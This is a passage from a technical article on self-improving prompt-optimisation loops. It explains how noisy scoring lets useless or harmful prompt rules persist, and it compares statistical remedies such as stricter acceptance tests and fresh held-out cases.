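With 256 validation cases and the same budget, the two figures in the first three rows differed by at most 3 points. The last two rows fit the formula, because a good starting prompt leaves little to gain and most of the apparent progress is luck. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so they don't have this problem.

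### How a lucky rule stays in a policy

Suppose the policy that scored 221 contains a new rule that does nothing useful. The next prompt presents this policy as the best so far and doesn't show that the episodes were easy. When the model reflects on why the policy did well, the new rule is an obvious explanation, so the model is likely to keep it and may build on it.

The inflated score then makes the rule hard to remove. Suppose the model writes a policy without the rule that is 10 points better, with a true average of 210. The new policy has to beat the inflated score of 221 to replace the old one, and over 10 episodes it has only about a 12% chance of doing so. If the loop reran both policies on fresh episodes, the better one would win about 77% of the time.

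Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, tested directly whether a loop can remove one bad rule without picking up others. Small Qwen2.5 models solved school maths problems under a prompt with one deliberately harmful instruction. Another model proposed one edit per round, and the loop kept an edit if the score rose on the same 40 problems. A check on 120 fresh problems showed which edits had really helped:

| Model | Edits kept per run | Share that didn't help | Share that did harm |
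|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 3.4 | 42% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 3.0 | 30% | 10% |

Deleting the harmful instruction raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, a gain that is easy to detect even on 40 problems. The loop was much worse at rejecting small edits, some of which were new maladaptive rules. When there was no large fault to fix and the models' answers varied at random, the loop kept 13 to 21 useless or nearly useless edits per run.

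Shawn's remedy is to require more evidence before the loop accepts an edit. The test works like a bet with a starting stake of 1. When only the new prompt solves a problem, the stake grows by half, and when only the old one does, the stake is halved. Problems that both prompts solve or both fail don't change it. The loop accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight increases (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). If the new prompt is no better than the old one, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In the runs with the planted instruction, the loop accepted only the edit that removed that instruction.

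Strict rules can also reduce the gains, though. With a milder planted instruction, the strict rule gained 14 percentage points and the simple rule gained 18. In Hu and Tang's longer runs, none of the stricter rules they compared reliably beat keeping whatever scored higher. One standard statistical test missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement on classifying questions, because it rejected good edits along with lucky ones. A strict rule suited Shawn's runs because they had one big improvement to find, but it is a poor fit when progress comes through many small steps.

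More test cases are a safer remedy, but they don't always improve the result either. When Hu and Tang raised the number of cases from 16 to 256 in their own loop, the real gain on classifying questions rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points with the smaller model, while the gain on school maths hardly changed. Fresh cases do reliably correct a loop's estimate of its own gain. Scoring the first and current prompts on 64 unused cases removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

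Luck in the order of tasks can also affect the scores of agents that store lessons as they go. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) retested two such methods. When the tasks were shuffled, performance fell by 4.5% instead of rising by the expected 1.5%. The paper suggests that incomplete task descriptions are part of the cause.

Srikanth and colleagues warn that one noisy comparison can make the loop adopt a bad rewrite, which every later rewrite then builds on. Their loop wrote a rule to guard against lucky scores, which lowers a candidate's score according to its distance from the median of the top candidates. But the rule leaves the candidates in the same order, and when they replayed it on their test runs, it had never changed which candidate the agent selected.
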